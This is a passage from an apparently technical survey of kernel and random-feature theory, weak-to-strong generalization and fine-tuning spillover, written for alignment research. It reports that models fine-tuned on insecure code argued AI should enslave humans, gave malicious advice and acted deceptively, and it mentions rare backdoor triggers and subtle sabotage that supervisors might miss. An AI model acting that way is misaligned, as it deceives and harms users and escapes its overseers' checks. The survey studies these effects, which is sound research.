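Far fewer examples are enough to identify the right parity. A wrong parity agrees with the label of a random input half the time, so the chance that any of the 4,059 wrong ones matches all the labels in 20 examples is at most 4,059/2²⁰, or about 0.4%. A learner that checks every candidate therefore needs less than a hundredth of the data that a kernel needs.

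A ridge penalty doesn't lift the kernel's limit, and neither does choosing the training inputs carefully before seeing the labels. The initial output of a linearised network adds at most one function to the span. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) shows that the smaller of n and q sets the limit for a model with only q features, so a random-feature model can be limited by too few training examples or too few features.

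The proof requires a kernel that doesn't depend on the target. The kernel k(x, x′) = p(x)p(x′) learns the parity p from a single example but can't learn any of the other 4,059 parities. A network that learns features can use the labels to move its kernel towards such a kernel.

The bound has two weaknesses as an argument for neural networks. First, it concerns squared error, but a classifier only has to get the sign right. A prediction equal to a twentieth of the correct parity always has the right sign, yet its squared error is 0.90. Second, parities may be hard for networks to learn too. *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024) notes that Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, finds a parity quickly if every label is correct, but calls the version with random label errors one of the most long-standing challenges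 in learning theory. According to *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025), every known algorithm for noisy k-bit parities takes time that grows as d to a power proportional to k.

Networks have a clearer advantage on targets they can learn in stages. *The merged-staircase property* studies functions such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, in which each term adds one bit to those before it. A two-layer network can find the first bit from the simplest term, which makes the next term easier to find. With a fixed kernel, finding the first bit doesn't make the next term easier to find, because the features don't change.

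### Single neurons and quadratic functions

In *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, Yehudai and Shamir (2019) proved that random-feature models need exponentially many features or exponentially large weights to approximate a single ReLU neuron, which gradient-based training is known to learn. The inputs in their proof have d independent standard normal coordinates. To approximate the neuron with a squared error of at most 1/50, the number of features times the largest weight must be at least exp(cd)/(200d⁴), where c is a positive constant. This bound applies even to features from a random network of any depth.

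The proof builds a wave-like function out of roughly 6d² ReLU neurons. A wave in a random direction has almost no correlation with any function chosen in advance, so a moderate number of fixed features will fail to fit it. If those features could fit every neuron, they could also fit the wave, so there must be some neuron they cannot fit. When the features come from randomly drawn weights, the same is true of neurons pointing in every direction, by symmetry. For arbitrary features, including kernels, the theorem guarantees only that at least one such neuron exists.

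The assumptions are fairly extreme. The target's weight vector has length d³ and its bias can be as large as about 6d⁴, so the neuron's outputs can be enormous and an error of 1/50 is very strict. The theorem also doesn't rule out using a small number of features with exponentially large weights, although Yehudai and Shamir conjecture that these wouldn't help. They also prove that random features can learn low-degree polynomials, which is consistent with the theorem because such polynomials can't represent a neuron this steep.

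Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*, chose a much gentler target, a quadratic function of normally distributed inputs, and neurons that square their weighted sums. They assumed unlimited data, so any remaining error comes from having too few neurons. Suppose the target depends equally on a tenth of the input directions and ignores the rest. Their formulas then give these errors, as a fraction of the error from the best constant prediction:

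| Neurons per input dimension | Random features | Linearised network | Fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlimited | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

The linearised network fits the target along directions that its random starting weights span, while the trained network turns its neurons towards the directions that matter for the target. The trained network's advantage disappears once there are as many neurons as input dimensions. Ghorbani and colleagues expect it to persist for higher-degree polynomials, because a linearised network cannot fit those with any fixed number of neurons per dimension.

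How much worse a kernel does than a network also depends on the inputs. In *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (2020), the target again depends on a few directions, but the inputs may vary more along those directions than along others. If they do, an ordinary kernel already gives the right directions large weights and can perform almost as well as a network. When the researchers added noise to images, which spreads the variation over irrelevant directions, the kernels' accuracy fell much faster than the networks'. This helps to explain why kernels are competitive with networks on some datasets and much worse on others.

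### How the kernel changes in real networks

On CIFAR-10, trained networks outperformed the exact kernel of Arora's team by about 6 points and the lazy classifiers of Chizat and colleagues by about 30, partly because the lazy classifiers were hard to optimise. These results date from 2018 and 2019 and come from networks that are small by current standards.

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, studied when during training the kernel changes in useful ways. They trained image classifiers normally up to a chosen point, froze the kernel there, and finished training with the linearised model. After three or four passes through the data, the frozen kernel outperformed the starting kernel by a factor of three. A kernel frozen between 15% and 45% of the way through training did as well as the whole network trained to the end.

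The kernel changed quickly at first and then at a slow, steady rate. To test what the early phase determines, Fort and colleagues also copied partly trained networks and trained each copy further on differently shuffled data. Copies made after the first two or three passes ended up in the same region of low error, while earlier copies could end up in different ones. So a linear model can describe most of a training run if it starts after the early, chaotic phase. This result is encouraging for kernel models of fine-tuning, which also starts from a trained network, but in these experiments the data stayed the same before and after the kernel was frozen.

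The kernel mostly changes in ways that improve its fit to the target. Canatar and Pehlevan (2022), in *A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this in 36 image classifiers. The fit was better in deeper layers, and the NTK's fit improved during training. Across the networks, target fit on test images correlated with test accuracy (0.85). But one network with an almost perfect fit on its training images in its last two layers had a test accuracy of only 75%, compared with 95% for the best network. A kernel can fit the training labels very well because the network has memorised them.

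Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, found that larger learning rates lead to a better target fit. At a large rate, the kernel's top eigenvalue rises until training is on the edge of instability, then oscillates around that level. In a small network trained on two classes of photographs, target fit rose by 0.003 to 0.007 per step while the top eigenvalue was falling, and changed by between −0.0014 and 0.0003 per step while the eigenvalue was rising. An analysis that assumes infinitesimal steps, as NTK theory usually does, would miss this effect.

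To explain it, Jiang and colleagues analysed a two-layer linear network, a larger relative of c(z · x). If its weights have a simple structure that small starting weights tend to produce, the outputs on the training inputs are cv, for a number c and a list v, and the kernel is

K = c² XᵀX + v vᵀ

where XᵀX holds the inner products of the inputs. Once the network fits the labels y, v equals y/c and the last term is y yᵀ/c². Canatar and Pehlevan note that the ideal kernel for a target is the product of the target's values on the two inputs, and this is exactly what training has added. The smaller c is, the more the added term counts.

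Theories of such adaptive kernels are still limited. Jiang and colleagues mainly analyze a two-layer linear network and extend their analysis only partially to nonlinear ones. Other theories treat the change in the kernel as a small correction to the infinite-width limit. Canatar and Pehlevan doubt that this is enough, because the change can be large. In some fully trained classifiers, the kernel of the last hidden layer consists almost entirely of the product of the outputs.

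### Finding features in the trained kernel

Training changes a network's kernel, so researchers can examine the trained kernel for what the network has learned. *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK* (2025) starts from the conjecture that kernel regression with a network's final kernel reproduces the function the network learned, even where regression with its initial kernel would not. If so, the top eigenvectors of the final kernel might correspond to the features the network uses.

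The post tests this on two toy problems with known answers. In one, a small network has to store more features than it has neurons. The kernel's eigenvalues drop sharply at two points, one matching the number of features the network can reconstruct and the other matching the total number of features. In the other problem, a network learns to add numbers modulo 29. It fits its training examples early, then suddenly starts getting new examples right around the 90th pass through the data, which is called grokking. One group of large eigenvalues is present before training. A second group appears when the network groks, and its eigenvectors match sine and cosine waves in the sum and difference of the two numbers, which are known to be part of the network's solution.

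In both tests, the eigenvectors matched the true features only after being rescaled or rotated, and a researcher who doesn't know those features can't check whether such an adjustment is right. The method hasn't yet been tried on transformers, the type of network behind language models. It also describes a network after training, so it can't replace a prediction made before training.

Some alignment researchers want to build on kernel models despite their limits. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose tools that would bound how much the details left out of an explanation can affect a network's behaviour. The size of the kernel's eigenvalues is one candidate for measuring which details matter, but they warn that a feature can look negligible by such a measure and still have a decisive effect. Backdoors are an obvious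 worry because their triggers are rare.

### Does a theory of fine-tuning need feature learning?

Yang and Hu call the absence of feature learning "a fatal weakness" of NTK theory as a model of practical networks. This criticism is hard to answer for infinite-width kernels, which cannot explain why pretraining works. Defenders of kernel models can reply that pretraining has already supplied the features before alignment researchers start their work, so the empirical NTK at the pretrained weights contains everything needed for fine-tuning.

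The parity bound limits this reply. Suppose a developer fine-tunes on 200 examples that follow one of 4,060 perpendicular rules. For any given 200 inputs, a kernel fixed in advance can reach an error of 0.1 or less on at most 223 of those rules. Pretraining affects which rules these are, but it cannot raise the limit. The reply therefore works when fine-tuning brings out something the pretrained network can almost do already, and it fails when the task needs a combination of features that nothing in pretraining would have favoured.

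The fine-tuning experiments on RoBERTa are consistent with this. The kernel nearly matched fine-tuning on film reviews, which the pretrained model already handled well, but it fell further and further behind on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Another defence is that a theory can predict a network's outputs without describing its insides. This is true in principle. A Bayesian who starts with equal belief in all 4,060 parities and discards each one that conflicts with the data will probably find the right one within 20 examples, without anything resembling feature learning. But kernel regression corresponds to Bayesian inference with a Gaussian prior, and the parity bound applies to all such priors. The argument therefore supports theories without feature learning in general, but not kernels in particular. Whether kernels predict well enough is an empirical question, and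 for fine-tuning the evidence is mixed, since linearised models often match a network's accuracy but differ a good deal from it in their outputs.

Two papers from late 2026 address the question for in-context learning, in which a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. In Turnbull and Simon (2026), *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, each prompt contains several pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) that follow a hidden linear rule yᵢ = β · xᵢ plus noise, followed by a new x whose label the model must predict. The rules in the training prompts come from a limited pool. A model can memorise the pool and identify which rule applies, or it can estimate β from the prompt, which also works for rules outside the pool.

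Turnbull and Simon calculated the order in which a kernel learns functions of the prompt. It first learns the average rule in the pool, then the term (Σ yᵢxᵢ) · x, a crude form of regression that works for any rule because Σ yᵢxᵢ is roughly proportional to β. The more complicated terms it learns later pull the estimate towards the nearest rule in the pool, so the error on new rules falls and then rises. In random-feature networks, this error fell between about 100,000 and a million training prompts and was rising again beyond ten million.

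The theory also predicts that in transformers, which do learn features, memorisation depends on statistics of the pool beyond its mean and covariance. Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers on pools of 256 rules and changed only one such statistic, the kurtosis, which measures how often extreme values occur. Reducing the kurtosis delayed memorisation, and when it matched that of a normal distribution, the transformer kept generalising throughout training. This is good evidence that a fixed-feature model can correctly predict the order of events in a network that learns features, although the experiments covered only linear rules and normally distributed inputs. Turnbull and Simon accept that feature learning makes in-context learning more efficient.

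Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026) measured how much more efficient feature learning is than a kernel method at learning from examples in a prompt, in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*. The hidden rule in each task applies a nonlinear function to a · x, where x is the input and the direction a changes from task to task. The kernel learner passes each input through a fixed nonlinear feature map and then through a simple attention layer, the component that lets a transformer combine parts of its prompt. The feature learner applies attention to the raw inputs and learns the nonlinear function afterwards. For inputs with d dimensions, they proved that the kernel learner needs on the order of dᵏ examples in the prompt to recover the degree-k part of the rule. The feature learner recovers all the parts with a number of examples proportional to d.

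In their experiments, d was 32 and the training pool had 24 tasks:

| Training prompts | Error on known tasks, kernel | Error on known tasks, feature learner | Error on new tasks, kernel | Error on new tasks, feature learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36,864 | 0.088 | 0.061 | 0.675 | 0.421 |
| 1,200,000 | 0.037 | 0.046 | 0.657 | 0.354 |

With enough training, the kernel learner did better on the tasks it had seen, because it has far more trainable parameters to memorise them with. It also always benefits from a longer prompt at test time, whereas the feature learner can get worse when prompts differ in length from those it trained on. The kernel learner's feature map could represent the rule exactly, so missing features did not cause its poor score on new tasks. The comparison assumes that every rule has a linear part, which gives the feature learner some initial information about the direction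 a that a parity of two or more bits would not provide.

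## Strong students trained by weak teachers

In the examples so far, the training labels were correct apart from random noise. In alignment training, the labels often come from people who judge whether a model's answer is honest, safe or what the user asked for. Those judgements are reliable only if the people understand the answer, and nobody can check a million lines of intricate code this way. If developers fine-tune a very capable model on human judgements of such answers, it may learn what the judges intended or it may learn to reproduce their mistakes.

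### An experiment with small models as supervisors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found a way to study this problem before models outgrew their human supervisors. Working at OpenAI, they replaced the human with a small language model:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model, the teacher, on correct labels, and let it label new examples.
2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model, the student, on the teacher's labels alone.
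3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done.

They scored the student by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

(student − teacher) / (large model with correct labels − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% of test questions right, the student 70%, and the large model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and that model. A student that only imitates its teacher would also get 60% and recover none of the gap.

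All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. On 22 language classification tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was roughly as capable as GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers, but could recover more than 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. In reward modelling, where a model predicts which of two answers people will prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% and almost never more than 20%. This is a bad sign, because reward modelling is the only one of the three tasks that developers use to align models.

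Burns and colleagues also changed the training objective to reward the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), states that a GPT-2-level model can draw out most of GPT-4's capabilities. This claim refers to the language tasks with the changed objective, which also relied on knowing roughly how many examples belong to each class.

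A student can outperform its teacher without any prior knowledge of the task, though GPT-4 may do so by drawing on what it learned in pretraining. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large pretrained model already represents the task well, so the teacher's labels only have to elicit that knowledge.

### A student with more random features

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) study a random-feature network with many neurons that learns from a teacher of the same type with few. The teacher trains on unlimited correct labels, so only its small size limits its accuracy. The student starts from an output of zero and learns by gradient descent from unlimited examples labelled only by the teacher.

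A single random neuron responds mostly along the kernel's strong directions and a little along a great many weak ones. To fit the target, the teacher has to combine its few neurons, and it doesn't have enough of them to make all the weak parts cancel. Its output therefore contains some of the target plus a residue in weak directions. The student has so many neurons that it learns each direction separately, like the linearised networks described earlier. After training for a time t, it has learned the fraction

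1 − exp(−λt)

of whatever the teacher's output contains along a direction with eigenvalue λ. The rule is the same for signal and error, so the student can separate them only if they lie in directions with different eigenvalues.

Suppose the target has power 1 and lies in a direction with eigenvalue 1. The teacher outputs the full target plus an error with mean square 0.3. In the first case, the error is spread over directions with eigenvalue 0.01. In the second, it lies in another direction with eigenvalue 1.

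| Stopping time t | Signal learned | Weak-direction error learned | Student's squared error, first case | Student's squared error, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1% | 0.135 | 0.255 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 4.9% | 0.0008 | 0.296 |
| 20 | 100% | 18% | 0.010 | 0.300 |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 0.120 | 0.300 |
| 500 | 100% | 99.3% | 0.296 | 0.300 |

At t = 5 in the first case, the missing signal contributes 0.00005 to the student's error and the mistakes copied from the teacher contribute 0.0007. The total is about 1/400 of the teacher's error. If training continues, the student slowly copies more of the teacher's mistakes, and by t = 500 it is hardly better than the teacher.

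In the second case, the student learns the mistake as fast as it learns the signal. Its error is lowest, at 0.23, if training stops at about t = 1.5. Multiplying the teacher's output by 0.77 would give the same improvement, so the gain doesn't come from separating the signal from the mistake.

In the first case, it is also hard to know when to stop training. The student gets closer to the teacher's labels throughout training, so a developer who monitors agreement with those labels would never stop at t = 5. Burns and colleagues met this problem with real models. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment, as judged by correct labels, increased the recovered share on language tasks by about 15 percentage points. This was about 10 points better than stopping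 by agreement with the teacher's labels, so most of the benefit required correct labels.

### How much the student can gain

One unrealistic feature of the teacher in the table is that it outputs all of the signal and then adds an error. Unlike that teacher, one fitted by least squares could not reduce its error just by scaling its output down, because least squares makes the error perpendicular to the output. If the target has power 1 and the least-squares teacher's error is 0.3, its output has power 0.7, and the overlap between its output and the target is also 0.7.

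For a target in a single direction, the teacher's output therefore contains 70% of the signal. The missing 30% contributes 0.3² = 0.09 to the teacher's error of 0.3, and mistakes in other directions contribute the remaining 0.21. Early stopping can remove nearly all of the 0.21. But the student cannot learn more signal than the labels contain, so its error is at least 0.09, the square of the teacher's error. With the eigenvalues of the first case and t = 5, the student's error is 0.093.

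Medvedev and colleagues prove a limit of this kind for general targets. If the target has power 1, the student's output layer starts at zero, and the teacher's squared error is E, then the student's squared error is at least 0.75E². Good teachers therefore leave proportionally more room for improvement than bad ones. For a target in a single direction, an error of 0.01 can fall no lower than 0.0001, and an error of 0.9 no lower than 0.81. This result gives little reason to hope that a very poor supervisor will be enough.

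They also studied how close a student can come to the limit. In a linear random-feature model, the student's error can be as small as the square of the teacher's, up to constant factors. For ReLU features, they proved that it can be as small as the teacher's error raised to the power 1.49, so a teacher error of 0.01 would become about 0.001.

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, derived the full quadratic improvement for ReLU networks, in which the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's. Their inputs and inner weights are random points on a sphere in d dimensions, the student is infinitely wide, and the target is a spherical harmonic, a wave-like pattern on the sphere that is a polynomial of some fixed degree. For a degree-two target and a teacher with d³ neurons, the teacher's error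 is of order 1/d, and the student's is of order 1/d² if its training stops at a suitable time. With d = 100, the teacher has a million neurons and an error of order 0.01, while the student's error is of order 0.0001. The result assumes, without proof, that ReLU features behave like Gaussian ones in the error formulas. In simulations with d between 8 and 28, the errors followed the formulas closely.

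The picture changes when the target has several parts. Oliveira and Paquette add a small degree-four component to the degree-two target and find two ways in which the student can fall short of the square:

- The teacher has d³ neurons, too few to learn the degree-four component, and this component has a share of the target's power of order 1/d. The teacher's error is of order 1/d, and so is the student's, even at the best stopping time. The student improves on the teacher by a constant factor at most.
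- The teacher has d⁵ neurons and can learn both components, and the share is of order 1/d⁵. The teacher's error is of order 1/d³, and the best student's is of order 1/d⁵ instead of 1/d⁶. By the time the student has learned the small component, it has also begun to copy the teacher's mistakes in other degree-four directions.

If the teacher can learn every component, then for any mixture, some stopping times give a student whose error shrinks faster than the teacher's as d grows. The first example is more worrying for alignment. The teacher looks good because it gets the large, simple part of the task right, but the student inherits its failure on the small, complicated part. A human supervisor who judges ordinary answers well but misses subtle sabotage would be in a similar position.

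These limits concern squared error, which can be large even when a classifier gets every answer right, as in the earlier parity example. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) studies a classification problem with Gaussian inputs in which the teacher's labels are barely better than random guesses. Depending on the parameters, the student either generalises almost perfectly or does no better than guessing. So in binary classification a poor teacher can produce an accurate student, provided that the slight signal in its labels lies in a direction the student learns easily.

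### Noisy and badly tuned teachers

Medvedev's teacher has unlimited data but too few neurons, whereas real supervisors also learn from limited, noisy data. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the teacher a finite number of noisy labels, which it fits by ridge regression on random features. The student does the same with fresh inputs that the teacher has labelled. They assume that eigenvalues and target power follow power laws, as in the earlier scaling-law calculations, and ask whether the student's error can fall with a better exponent than the teacher's.

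A student cannot outperform its teacher if the teacher has the best possible ridge penalty and number of features. Otherwise, a suitable student always does better when noise dominates the teacher's error.

For example, let the i-th eigenvalue be i^(−2) and the target's power in direction i fall as i^(−3). A teacher with more features than examples fits n noisy labels with almost no ridge penalty. This spreads the noise over about n directions, and the teacher's error levels off as n grows. Suppose a student then trains on n fresh inputs labeled by the teacher, with a ridge penalty that lets it learn only about the top n^(1/3) directions. It inherits the noise in about n^(1/3) of the n noisy directions, so the inherited noise and the signal it misses are both of order n^(−2/3). A thousand times as much data therefore reduces the student's error a hundredfold, while the teacher doesn't improve.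 No method that learned directly from the n noisy labels the teacher was trained on could have a better exponent than the student's.

The formula behind this result is an approximation. The error in this example falls too quickly for the proof to show that the formula matches the student's true error, but experiments on handwritten digits agreed with the formula.

Wu and colleagues also prove that the student can improve the exponent only if it effectively fits fewer directions than the teacher, even though it is the "strong" model. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for linear regression. When teacher and student both use a plain ridge penalty, the student can outperform the teacher only if the teacher's ridge is smaller than its optimal value.

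A poorly chosen ridge penalty in GPT-2 would be an odd explanation for GPT-4's success over it. A second result of Moniri and Hassani is closer to what pretraining does. They give the student a penalty that is lighter in some directions than in others. If the lighter directions suit the target, the student can beat even a teacher with the best possible ridge penalty. In kernel terms, the student has a better target fit, which Wei and colleagues found pretraining provides.

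### Errors the student cannot copy

Early stopping and a ridge penalty both prevent a student from copying teacher mistakes that it could otherwise fit, but some students can't fit those mistakes even without regularization. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) explains the student's gain by its misfit, which is the trained student's remaining error on the teacher's labels.

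Suppose that the functions the student can produce form a linear space, that the target belongs to this space, and that training finds the member closest to the teacher's output. The student's remaining distance from the teacher is then perpendicular to its distance from the target, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

teacher's error = student's error + misfit

If the teacher's error is 0.3 and the student cannot reproduce 0.2 of it (the misfit), the student's error is 0.1. The equation is attractive because the misfit, unlike the true error, can be measured without correct labels. But the equation requires that the student can represent the target, and nobody can check this from the teacher's labels. A student that fits the labels badly because it can't do the task also has a large misfit.

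An infinitely wide student trained to convergence matches its teacher exactly, so its misfit is zero and, by the equation, so is its gain over the teacher. This is why the student model in Medvedev's paper has to stop training early.

Yijun Dong and co-workers (2025) give a related account based on intrinsic dimension, the number of directions that a model effectively uses for the task. As Moniri and Hassani describe it, both models can represent the target almost perfectly, so nearly all of the teacher's error comes from noise in its training data. The student inherits that error along the directions it shares with the teacher and reduces it along the others. The student does better than the teacher if its features describe the task in fewer dimensions than the teacher's do. A larger model can meet this condition when better pretraining has given it a more compact description of the task.

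Burns and colleagues ran a test that separates errors a student can copy from errors it can't. They trained linear classifiers on a language model's frozen features for a set of science questions. In one version, the teacher used only some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce the teacher exactly. It copied the teacher's mistakes and barely improved on it. In a second version, they flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the first teacher's. The student could not predict the flips, and it became much more accurate than its labels. Finally, they added random flips to the labels of a teacher that the student could reproduce. The student filtered out the flips and ended up about as accurate as the teacher had been without them.

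These classifiers had only a light ridge penalty, so stronger regularisation might have given different results. Even so, the test shows that label accuracy is a poor guide to how well a student trained on those labels will perform, because the student's features determine which label errors it can avoid learning.

### What frozen features leave out

All the theorems so far concern students with fixed features. Moniri and Hassani object that fine-tuning can change a model's features, and they cite the OpenAI experiments as evidence that students gain much more when it does. The experiments support this, but less clearly. Burns and colleagues report that fine-tuning gave better results than training only a linear classifier on frozen features, and that the qualitative trends were similar. Fine-tuning also works better with correct labels, so part of the difference in accuracy is unrelated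 to weak teachers. On a subset of the language tasks, the large model trained on correct labels reached 82% accuracy when fine-tuned and 72% with frozen features.

Another result from the same experiments is harder to reconcile with fixed features. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned the large model on the teacher's flawed labels, froze it, and then trained a linear classifier on its new features with correct labels. The classifier reached 78% accuracy, against 72% with the original features, so training on partly wrong labels had made the right answers easier to extract from the model's features. In a fixed-feature model, the accuracy would have stayed the same because fine-tuning would not have changed the features.

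A student with frozen features can still substantially outperform its teacher on a real task, at least on images. Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on top of DINO, a family of vision models that learned their features without any labels, using labels from AlexNet, an early image classifier. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. The classifier on the better DINO model reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct labels, so training on AlexNet's labels recovered 42% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and the accuracy reached with correct labels.

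Theories in which features change during training are at an early stage. In the third setting of Moniri and Hassani, the target has an easy part that is specific to the task and a hard part that many tasks share. The student learned the hard part during pretraining, and the teacher cannot learn it. A single gradient step on the first layer, using the teacher's labels, is enough for the student to learn the easy part without losing the hard one. The student can then supply a part of the answer that the teacher's labels lack, which no student in the random-feature theorems can do. This resembles the original hope of Burns and colleagues that the teacher would indicate the task and the student would apply what it already knows. However, the analysis assumes that the student knows the hard part and covers only one training step, so it doesn't show whether longer training on the teacher's labels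 would erase that knowledge.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes the full course of gradient descent for a small convolutional network with ReLU neurons, taught by a linear network. The data contain signals of different difficulty, mixed with noise unrelated to the labels. When data are plentiful, stopping early helps this student too, even though it learns its own features. The main conclusion of the fixed-feature calculation therefore seems to hold in at least one model without fixed features. Neither theory shows how much feature learning adds in a language model.

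### Are human errors like a small network's errors?

In the random-feature theorems, the teacher's mistakes land in weak directions because its few neurons are drawn at random, independently of what the student learns easily. Human supervisors don't have this independence from a language model, because people wrote most of its pretraining text. A model that predicts human writing well probably has strong features for what a person would think of an answer, including when the person is wrong. In the earlier calculation, this corresponds to a supervisor error in a direction with eigenvalue 1, which the student copies at every useful stopping time.

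Burns and colleagues describe this as one of the two main differences between their experiment and the real problem. Their student models had never been trained to imitate small language models, so they may have found the teachers' mistakes unusually hard to learn. Larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller students did.

That trend may not continue. *Weak to strong generalization*, a post on LessWrong, argues that a student has to be much stronger than its teacher to imitate it faithfully, just as a computer has to be far more powerful than an old game console to emulate it. A student that is only somewhat stronger may have to treat the teacher's errors as random rather than learn to reproduce them. On this view, the students of 2023 could have benefited from being too weak to model their teachers, and a much stronger model would lose that benefit.

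Burns and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which imitation is trivial, by adding a sentence stating the teacher's answer to every question. The average share of the gap that students recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the objective that rewards confidence, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.05. They also created sets of labels that were equally inaccurate but wrong on different questions. The student learned the pattern quickly when the wrong labels were on the longest questions, but often kept improving throughout training when they were scattered at random. People who judge answers under time pressure probably make more mistakes on long ones, so the first pattern is more realistic.

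The second difference is that the pretraining text contained human-level answers to many of the test tasks. GPT-4 may have needed little supervision to produce them. A model with abilities beyond any human's will not have been trained on examples of superhuman work, so weak labels may be less effective at drawing those abilities out.

Reward modelling, where the result was poor, is the part of the experiment closest to a test on human judgements, although the teachers were still small models. Burns and colleagues do not settle on a cause. Under the fixed-feature calculation, two possible explanations are that the teachers' mistakes lay in strong directions or that the signal lay in weak ones, and there is some evidence for each. Stopping training at the best moment increased the recovered share by only about 5 points, compared with 15 on the language tasks, as would be expected if the students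 learned signal and mistakes at similar speeds. First training the students to predict the text of the answers, without any preference labels, raised the share by 10 to 20 points. This extra training can't have corrected the teachers' mistakes, so it presumably strengthened the features that carry the signal. Together, the two measures brought the share to 30–40%.

Developers can partly check for such problems if they have a specific human bias in mind, such as a preference for long or confident answers. They can write the bias as a function of the answer and calculate how much of it lies in the strong directions of the pretrained model's kernel. If most of it does, early stopping won't remove it. Developers can't use this check to find a bias that nobody has thought of. Burns and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which third-graders supervise a strong model on questions that adults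 can answer. The children's mistakes would be human ones, and adults could count how many of them the model learned.

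## Side effects of fine-tuning on a narrow task

Burns and colleagues tested each student on the kind of question its teacher had labelled, but fine-tuning can also change a model's answers to questions unrelated to the training data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to write insecure code, and the models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al.) had first reported the effect in GPT-4o, which argued that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. The same insecure code had no such effect when the training data included a benign reason for it, such as a lesson on computer security.

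The size of the effect depends heavily on which questions the model is asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original team found misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions it had picked for showing interesting behaviour, and 6% of the time on 48 questions it had fixed in advance.

In late 2025 Betley and other co-workers described a stranger, related effect called weird generalisation. A model trained to use archaic names for birds can take on a 19th-century persona even when it answers questions that don't involve birds. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues call all such changes on inputs that fine-tuning was not meant to affect "spillover". They prove that fine-tuning cannot avoid it under certain conditions.

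### Changing one answer

Suppose a developer wants to raise a model's output on one input s by 1, and the model is a linear fit on fixed features. Many changes to the weights would do this. Gradient descent on s alone moves the weights only along φ(s), so it finds the shortest one, φ(s)/k(s, s). The output on any other input x then changes by

k(x, s)/k(s, s)

Suppose s has features (0.6, 0.8) and fine-tuning changes its output by 1. Since k(s, s) is 1, the output on any other input changes by that input's kernel value with s. The output changes by 0.6 for an input with features (1, 0) and by 6 for one with features (10, 0). The second input is more than ten times as far from s as the first, so being far from s does not keep an input's output from changing. Only inputs whose features are at right angles to those of s keep their old outputs.

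On this account, training on insecure code can lead to malicious advice even if the two don't look alike, as long as their gradients share a large component. This is compatible with a popular explanation based on personas. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Miles Wang and co-workers found "misaligned persona" features inside language models that predict emergent misalignment and can switch it on or off. A persona feature that influences both code and advice would be a shared component of this kind.

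The kernel account can also explain the result for the harmless version of the insecure code. Changing the prompt changes the training example's features, and if the prompt asks for insecure code, the model starts with a smaller error and has less to learn. But the account could have explained the opposite result just as easily, so it makes a prediction only if someone measures the kernel beforehand.

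One way to protect x = (1, 0) is to add it to the training set with its current output as the label. The shortest change that raises s by 1 and leaves the output on x unchanged is (0, 1.25), which is longer than the original (0.6, 0.8). Protecting x therefore increases the spillover onto an input with features (0, 1), whose output moves by 1.25 instead of 0.8.

A penalty on the size of the change is less useful. With a ridge of 1, the output on s rises by 0.5 and the output on x by 0.3. The ratio is still 0.6, so the spillover shrinks only because the model learns half as much.

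### A lower bound on spillover

Awasthi and colleagues extend this reasoning to nonlinear networks and to several training examples. They define the spillover on a population of inputs as half the average squared change in the network's output. The population can be any inputs on which the developer wants the output to stay the same, such as ordinary conversations.

The bound depends on which directions fine-tuning can use. These directions form the fine-tuning tangent space, which consists of all linear combinations of the gradients at the fine-tuning examples. The tangent-space overlap γ is defined so that γ² is the smallest average squared change that a step of length one in this space can cause in the linearised model's outputs on the population. If γ is positive, a step in any direction available to fine-tuning changes those outputs.

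The theorem concerns gradient descent with small steps on squared loss, and assumes the following:

1. The gradients at the fine-tuning examples are linearly independent, with some margin.
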